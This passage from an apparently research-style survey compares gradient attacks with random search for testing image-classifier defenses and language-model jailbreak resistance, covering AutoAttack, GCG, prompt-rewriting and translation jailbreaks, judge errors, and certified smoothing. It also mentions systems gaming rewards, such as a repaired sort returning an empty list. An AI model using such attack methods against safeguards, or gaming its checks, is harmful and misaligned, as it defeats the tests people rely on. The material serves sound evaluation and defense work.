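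The other two are similarities that Bandits uses. Successive gradients are similar (their cosine similarity is about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction), and so are the gradients of neighboring pixels.

Ilyas and colleagues also proved that NES, the earlier attack, was already nearly the best way to estimate a completely unknown gradient from a few queries, so any large improvement required knowing something about the gradient in advance. Using those two similarities cut the average number of queries from 1,735 to 1,117 and the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6%.

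Another possibility is that only a few directions matter, as Gasnikov and colleagues suggested for fine-tuning. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) replaces the number of dimensions in the theory with an "effective dimension", which depends on how sharply the function curves in each direction. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) uses a related ratio, the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest one. If one direction had a curvature of 1 and the other 150,527 had a curvature of 0.0001, the ratio would be only about 16. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, so the idea is hard to check on a large network. As far as Ilyas and colleagues could tell, image gradients are not concentrated in a few pixels, so any important directions would have to be patterns spread over many pixels.

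If the knowledge built into a search's proposals matters, removing it should slow the search, and knowledge that doesn't suit the target should hurt performance. Both happened with images. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced random squares with scattered pixels of random sign, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 401. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, which made it perform poorly under a Euclidean limit.

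The attacker's knowledge only made the image attack more efficient, since changing scattered pixels also fooled the undefended network every time. Knowledge often mattered more in attacks on language models. A better template accounted for most of the success against R2D2, and combinations of jailbreak techniques chosen by experts worked far more often than random ones.

"Simple" therefore describes the rule for accepting changes better than it describes the whole attack.

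### Weak gradients over words

If gradients are a poor guide to words, random changes should work about as well as gradients on text, even though they do worse on image classifiers with sound gradients. Random token swaps came close to the gradient-based GCG in two comparisons, but GCG did much better in *Claudini*'s test, so gradients over words seem to carry some information.

Rando and colleagues point out that automated attacks on image classifiers beat anything people could do by hand, but in early 2025 people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst prompts for a language model. Many successful attacks by people relied on things like social engineering or long conversations, which are hard to express as a loss function.

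Random token swaps have the same handicap as GCG. Both methods make small edits to an existing string, and neither is likely to produce a new way of framing a request. Weak gradients can therefore explain why GCG loses its usual advantage on text, but not why a random suffix search would beat it. The methods that could propose whole new prompts gained the most. By October 2025, one run of an evolutionary search in which a language model wrote the changes was roughly as good as a skilled individual.

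### One success in many tries

An attacker can fail thousands of times and still win, because the defender has to stop every attempt. This should help any attack that can be repeated with some variation, and it does help gradient attacks. On the MNIST network with masked gradients, running PGD from a hundred random starts roughly halved the accuracy left by a single run, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean distance of 2.5.

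Extra tries help simple search more than other attacks only when its tries take less effort or vary more. PGD from a fixed starting point on a deterministic model gives the same result every time, so repeating it is useless. Randomly changing a prompt's spelling takes no effort and gives a new prompt every time.

The number of tries also doesn't predict success well across the cases. Language models that could learn from their failed attacks did far better than models that had as many tries but couldn't learn. Testing guided by a failure predictor found the humanoid's falls in a tiny fraction of the episodes that random testing needed.

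If this explanation is right, limiting an attacker's tries should help the defender even if the model stays the same. Blacklight's early success fits this, although later adaptive attacks weakened the defense.

### Defenses fitted to one attack

A defense may also fail because its designers built and tested it against one kind of attack. If so, any sufficiently different attack should do better, whether or not it uses gradients. The success of two gradient methods supports this explanation. PGD broke the denoiser that had won a defense competition, and adapted versions of GCG beat several prompt injection defenses.

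Fitting can also hide gradients. Tramèr and colleagues, cited by Uesato and colleagues, found that a network trained on attacks that take a single gradient step can learn to mask its gradients, because making that one step fail is easier than removing the adversarial examples. Starting the attack from a random point helps prevent masking.

Choosing which defenses to publish can have the same effect without any training. Suppose researchers try twenty ideas and publish the few that survive PGD. Some of these will have fewer failures, and others will have failures that PGD misses. Readers can't tell which is which from PGD results alone. Because of the second group, measured robustness will on average be lower under a different attack than in the published results, even if that attack is no stronger than PGD overall.

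In Croce and Hein's tests, AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of 49 models, without being adapted to any defense. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, accuracy was 0.03 points higher under AutoAttack than under an earlier attack that had used far more computation. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy below the reported figures for 17 models.

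Adversarial training with PGD is the main counterexample. Its designers used the same kind of attack for training and testing, but SPSA found almost no failures that PGD had missed. Fitting a defense to one attack is less of a problem when that attack already finds most of the failures. R2D2, by contrast, was trained against GCG and failed once the prompt's structure changed.

### Do only the surprises get noticed?

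Simple search may look better than it is because people remember its surprising wins and rarely publish expected results, such as PGD beating random noise. This concern applies to several of the cases. Lehman and colleagues picked the best of 90 stories about evolution. The million-point exploit in Qbert came from one of three training runs, and the network usually failed to repeat it. The twelve language-model defenses were not a random sample, and the researchers chose an attack to suit each one.

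Tests that fix the attacks in advance and report every result provide better evidence. In Croce and Hein's main comparison, Square Attack beat all three gradient attacks on eight of nine MNIST models and tied on the ninth, where accuracy was zero. It won on only one of the 37 other models. Square Attack ran only once, with 5,000 queries per image, so a larger budget might have narrowed some of the gaps. But Croce and Hein both helped design it, so they had no reason to make it look weak.

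The sample covers only defenses from leading conferences, and some researchers never replied to requests for their models. Most of the strongest defenses were variants of adversarial training, which tends to leave gradients usable. A sample from 2018 would have included more defenses that hid gradients, and random search would probably have won more often.

*Claudini* and FAR.AI, which tested random jailbreak combinations, also reported both successes and failures against language models. FAR.AI's test shows how much the targets differ, though it did not include a gradient attack.

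These broader tests show that simple search is not generally stronger than following gradients. It did, however, repeatedly beat gradient attacks on the MNIST models under fixed settings, and elsewhere it occasionally exposed a large error. For example, one CIFAR-10 defense whose designers had reported 52.4% accuracy kept 32.34% under the best gradient attack and 20.44% under Square Attack.

### A faulty model or a faulty score

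Attacks on defenses and exploits of rewards can use the same search, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise a score. They differ in where the fault lies.

When random squares make a classifier label a cat as a bus, the attacker's score is accurate, because a margin below zero means the label is wrong. The fault is in the model, which needs better training. When GenProg "repairs" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, the program passes because the tests are inadequate, and the experiment needs a test that checks whether all the original numbers are still there.

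More search also has opposite effects in the two situations. A stronger attack on a classifier brings the measured accuracy closer to the true worst case, while more selection by a reward model makes its score less trustworthy, as Gao and colleagues found with their proxy scores.

Several of the six explanations apply only loosely to rewards. A game score or a set of program tests usually has no gradient to hide, so evolution didn't have to outperform a gradient attack to find the loopholes. There also wasn't always a defense to fit. The explanation that applies best is that a search finds the kinds of solution its proposals produce most readily.

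Many attacks on language models involve both kinds of fault, because the attacker relies on a second model to judge the answers. If the target produces harmful instructions, its safety training has failed. If it produces nonsense that the judge marks as harmful, the search has exploited an error in the judge, and the success rate may overstate how unsafe the target is.

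## What a test against gradient methods alone can show

Papers that propose a defense often report that PGD or a similar attack failed on most inputs. To conclude from this that the model is robust, a reader needs four premises:

1. The gradient attack failed on most of the inputs in the test.
2. The testers ran it properly, on the whole defense and for long enough.
3. When an input has an adversarial example, a properly run gradient attack usually finds it.
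4. The threat model covers the changes that matter in practice.

Only the first premise is a measurement, and it gives just an upper limit, since a model's true robust accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy under any one attack but can be far lower. The fourth premise is a problem for every kind of test. Carlini and colleagues concede that a model that withstands small pixel changes may still fail under realistic attacks, though one that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too. The dispute over gradients is about whether testers run gradient attacks properly and whether those attacks would find existing failures.

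### Two networks under the same attack

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under PGD in the 2018 retests. Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA, their gradient-free attack, succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, so adding it would lower the figure to about 46.8%. The MNIST network from the Square Attack tests kept 36.0% accuracy under PGD from 100 starting points but only 2.4% under random search, so the PGD result overstated its robustness by at least 33 points.

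On MNIST, going from one starting point to a hundred had roughly halved the accuracy, a warning that more starts would probably have lowered it further.

Even 46.8% is only an upper limit on the network's accuracy under attack. AutoAttack, the 2020 suite of three gradient attacks and Square Attack, lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.04%, and its best gradient attack alone lowered it to 44.28%. A better gradient attack therefore found more of the remaining failures than SPSA had. When a gradient-free attack finds no new failures, hidden gradients become less likely, but PGD may still have missed some failures.

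### Standards for testing image defenses

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist covers both ways a gradient test can go wrong. To make sure the attack has run properly, evaluators should attack the full defense end to end and check that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the success rate. They should also try at least one gradient-free attack and one that uses only the model's predicted labels, and confirm that both succeed less often than the gradient attacks. Running two nearly identical attacks adds little, and testing only with the attack used in training is dangerous.

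Evaluators should also combine attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose two attacks each reduce accuracy to 50%, but fool the model on different halves of the images. Measured with either attack alone, robust accuracy is 50%, but measured with both it is 0%.

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could pass every item, and some of the strongest defenses, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, had not been checked against all of them. Popovic and colleagues later made the same point about the older list of five warning signs.

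By 2020 nearly every new defense came with an adaptive attack, but the attacks were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them. They picked the defenses for variety and reported every result. Their attack on one defense lowered accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, roughly what the same model achieved with no defense.

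Most of their successful attacks followed gradients. One defense combined several networks and trained them to disagree about the wrong labels. Its designers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the test one change at a time, keeping the earlier changes:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' own test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
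| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images, with repeats | 0% |

This defense didn't need a gradient-free attack to expose it. The designers could have found the problem with the attack they were already using.

Another defense, k-winners-take-all, is designed to break the model's gradients. It keeps the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image changes which units are active and makes the loss jump. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Their black-box test was a transfer attack, which is often weak, and they did not try attacks that query the model directly. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random changes at each step of the attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

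Repeated sampling did surprisingly well against a third defense, which uses random draws to classify images. The defense had a 5% to 10% chance of mislabeling an unaltered digit on each try, so an attacker could send the same picture until the defense failed. A few thousand random changes per image reduced its accuracy on MNIST to below 50%, and PGD aimed at the one part of the model that mattered reduced it to below 5%.

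Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses.

### What each part of AutoAttack contributed

Croce and Hein automated as much of AutoAttack as they could. Two of its gradient attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with large steps and halve them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, they continue from the best image so far. One uses the usual training loss, and the other targets nine wrong labels in turn, using the loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third gradient attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack uses up to 5,000 queries.

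The table counts how often each attack, on its own, left the lowest accuracy on the 49 models without randomness.

| Attack | Times strongest | On which models |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack with the scale-free loss | 33 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet |
| Square Attack | 9 | Eight on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10 |
| FAB | 5 | CIFAR-10 |
| Gradient attack with the usual loss | 0 | None |
| Tie at 0% | 2 | One on CIFAR-10, one on MNIST |

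The gradient attack with the usual loss never came first here, but it was the strongest on all nine models that did use randomness.

On the eight MNIST models, Square Attack, a random search method, left accuracy 0.6 to 5.6 points lower than the best gradient attack did. On the one CIFAR-10 model, which used k-winners-take-all, the difference was 12 points. An evaluator who left out random search would have overestimated accuracy by about these amounts, and only on these nine models.

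Leaving out the gradient attacks would have been much worse. On a version of the ensemble that longer runs of PGD broke, Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy, while the best gradient attack left 0.01%. Even the designers' weak gradient test had lowered accuracy to 30.4%. Square Attack, which uses random search, also did badly against randomized defenses. On the seven randomized models where Croce and Hein ran it, it left 73% to 90% accuracy, compared with 7% to 49% for the best gradient attack.

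Combining the attacks image by image also helped. On one CIFAR-10 model, the two best attacks individually reduced accuracy to 29.7% and 29.1%, while the whole suite reduced it to 26.9%.

AutoAttack still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. It left the k-winners-take-all model with 18.5% accuracy. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack for longer, with ten restarts, accuracy dropped to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another network with the same defense. Croce and Hein therefore recommend AutoAttack as a "minimal test", to which evaluators should add attacks designed for the defense.

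### How defenders can reply

A test with the best possible white-box attack would also cover weaker attackers, which is why Carlini and colleagues limit their advice to white-box tests. But PGD is only one white-box attack, and an evaluator who never runs random search hasn't tested everything that full access allows.

A more practical reply is that real attackers can't make unlimited queries. The Square Attack results on the public MNIST benchmark took up to a million queries per image, which a company could easily block. If a defender's threat model allows only 10,000 queries, an attack that needs more doesn't refute the defender's claim. That claim covers only the service, though, so it fails once an attacker can search on a copy of the model. The query limit is also irrelevant to an evaluator who attacks a self-driving car's vision system to learn how badly it could behave on an unlucky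 day.

Defenders are also right that surviving random search proves no more than surviving PGD. Random search barely affected the ensemble. Running both is useful because they tend to fail on different models, so one has a fair chance of exposing a weakness that the other misses. Even then, noise inside a network can weaken both attacks.

### Testing language models

No gradient attack on language models is as dependable as PGD is on images, so a convincing test needs several kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues used gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers when they retested twelve defenses. A convincing test should also include repeated sampling, because it takes so little effort.

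Each attack also has settings, such as the prompt template, the search budget or the length of a suffix. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for reporting the best and the average success rate across settings, along with the share of requests that at least one setting broke. This last figure applies the image-by-image rule to text and is the closest to what a defender needs to know. But it can rise as the attacker adds settings, so it means little unless the evaluator also reports how many were tried.

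*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes folding the number of tries into the success rate. A success on the first query scores 1, and the score falls to 0.8 for a success on the last permitted query. But an attack that breaks 80% of requests on the first try and one that breaks every request on the last would both score 0.8. Plotting success rate against number of tries would distinguish them, which matters because a company that bans accounts quickly should worry about the first attack, while one that doesn't should worry about the second.

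Unequal budgets can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that hides the request in a science-fiction story. On Vicuna, a small open model, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 answers and the story attack only one. When both could generate five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. (The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, which may account for part of the reversal.)

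Two attacks that make the same number of queries can use different amounts of computation, because one may also compute gradients or query other language models, and some answers are much longer than others. A comparison between random search and GCG should therefore report both the number of queries and the total computation. If random search wins with equal queries but loses with equal computation, which result matters depends on whether the attacker is limited by queries or by computation.

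Evaluators also need to say whether a prompt must work more than once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports that success rates can drop sharply when a prompt has to pass ten repeat tests instead of one. A prompt that works half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of passing all ten. The ten-test standard is useful for measuring jailbreaks that people could share and reuse, but it would understate the danger from an attacker who needs a single harmful answer and is willing to ask again.

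### Checking the judge

The accuracy of a success curve depends on the judge that counts the successes. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into languages with little online text had a 96.0% success rate according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a stricter one. They also read Vicuna's final answers to this attack and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

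*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels. People labeled only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, and they agreed with about 22% of those flags. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The same judges would do better on ordinary output, which includes the obvious refusals that this selection left out. But an attack that makes thousands of tries and stops at the first flag collects the same kind of hard-to-judge answers.

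To correct for a judge's false alarms, people can check a sample of the flagged answers and multiply the reported success rate by the share that are really harmful. If the reported rate is 80% and half of the flagged answers are harmful, the corrected rate is 40%. The search can also collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, so that a single false alarm doesn't count as a success or end the search early.

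A judge can also favor a particular defense. Rando and colleagues point out that if a defender filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, the filter will block what the judge would have flagged, and the judge will also miss the harmful answers that get through.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose a developer sends a model 500 randomly varied harmful prompts and none of them works. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 500 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. The highest p that the test can't rule out at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

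(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

A success rate of up to about 0.6% per try is therefore still possible. An attacker who made 10,000 tries at that rate would expect about 60 successes, and the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 10²⁶. In general, after n failures and no successes, the test can't rule out a chance of

1 − 0.05^(N/n)

that an attacker will succeed at least once in N tries.

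| Failed tries in the test | Highest p not ruled out | Chance of success in 10,000 tries at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 5% |

The true p may be much lower than these limits, or even zero. But the developer needs about 600,000 failures to show by sampling alone that 10,000 tries would probably all fail.

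The calculation is also optimistic. If the 500 tries are five each for 100 requests, the 0.6% limit applies to the average request, and p could be as high as 45% for any single request. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the limit doubles to 1.2%. The formula also doesn't cover attackers who learn from their failures, because their later tries are better than their early ones.

No such calculation is possible for PGD from a fixed starting point, since repeating it on a model without randomness adds no information.

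### Guarantees that don't depend on an attack

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer on a given input. The proof holds whether the change comes from a gradient attack, random search or a method nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly with such a proof, is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound.

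An evaluator who has both a proven lower bound on robust accuracy and an attack result can see how good the attack was. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's test, the network's designers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a 0.64-point range. The best single gradient attack had left 94.88%. A test with gradient attacks alone would have overestimated this network's robust accuracy by between 0.9 and 1.6 points.

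Randomized smoothing is the leading way to certify large networks. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every copy and report the most common label.
3. From the votes, work out a lower confidence limit p_A on the probability of the winning label and an upper limit p_B on that of the runner-up.
4. Compute the certified radius r.

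*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the formula for the radius:

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.58, so no change with a smaller Euclidean length can alter the winning label.

With two classes, the formula becomes −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the share of noisy copies that get the losing label. This is the same as Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to the nearest error. The certificate doesn't need their assumption of a flat boundary, but it guarantees only the result of the vote, not the underlying network's answer on a single image.

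The guarantee also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the votes are a sample. Each certificate covers a single input, and it doesn't show that the label is right.

The radius is often small, too. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a change of Euclidean length 1.74, three times the radius in the example. Adding more noise can increase the radius but makes the copies harder to classify. Using more copies also helps, with diminishing returns. If all the votes agree, at 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.25, 200 copies certify a radius of about 0.46 and 100,000 copies about 0.95.

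*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input as typical, which is a lot of computation. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that certified radii are still usually smaller than changes people can't see, and that no defense yet combines proof, practical robustness and scalability.

When a certificate is weak, accuracy under attack can be much higher than certified accuracy. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found a gap of up to 30 percentage points, which it attributes to using only 200 noisy copies. But the attacks were transfer attacks, and accuracy under attack was measured only on inputs the model had originally classified correctly, so part of the gap may come from weak attacks and different scoring.

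Chatbots are harder to certify because randomized smoothing needs a fixed set of labels to vote on and a limit on what the attacker may change, and neither exists for jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues see little hope of defenses with principled guarantees as long as harmful output has no formal definition and attackers can write whatever they like.
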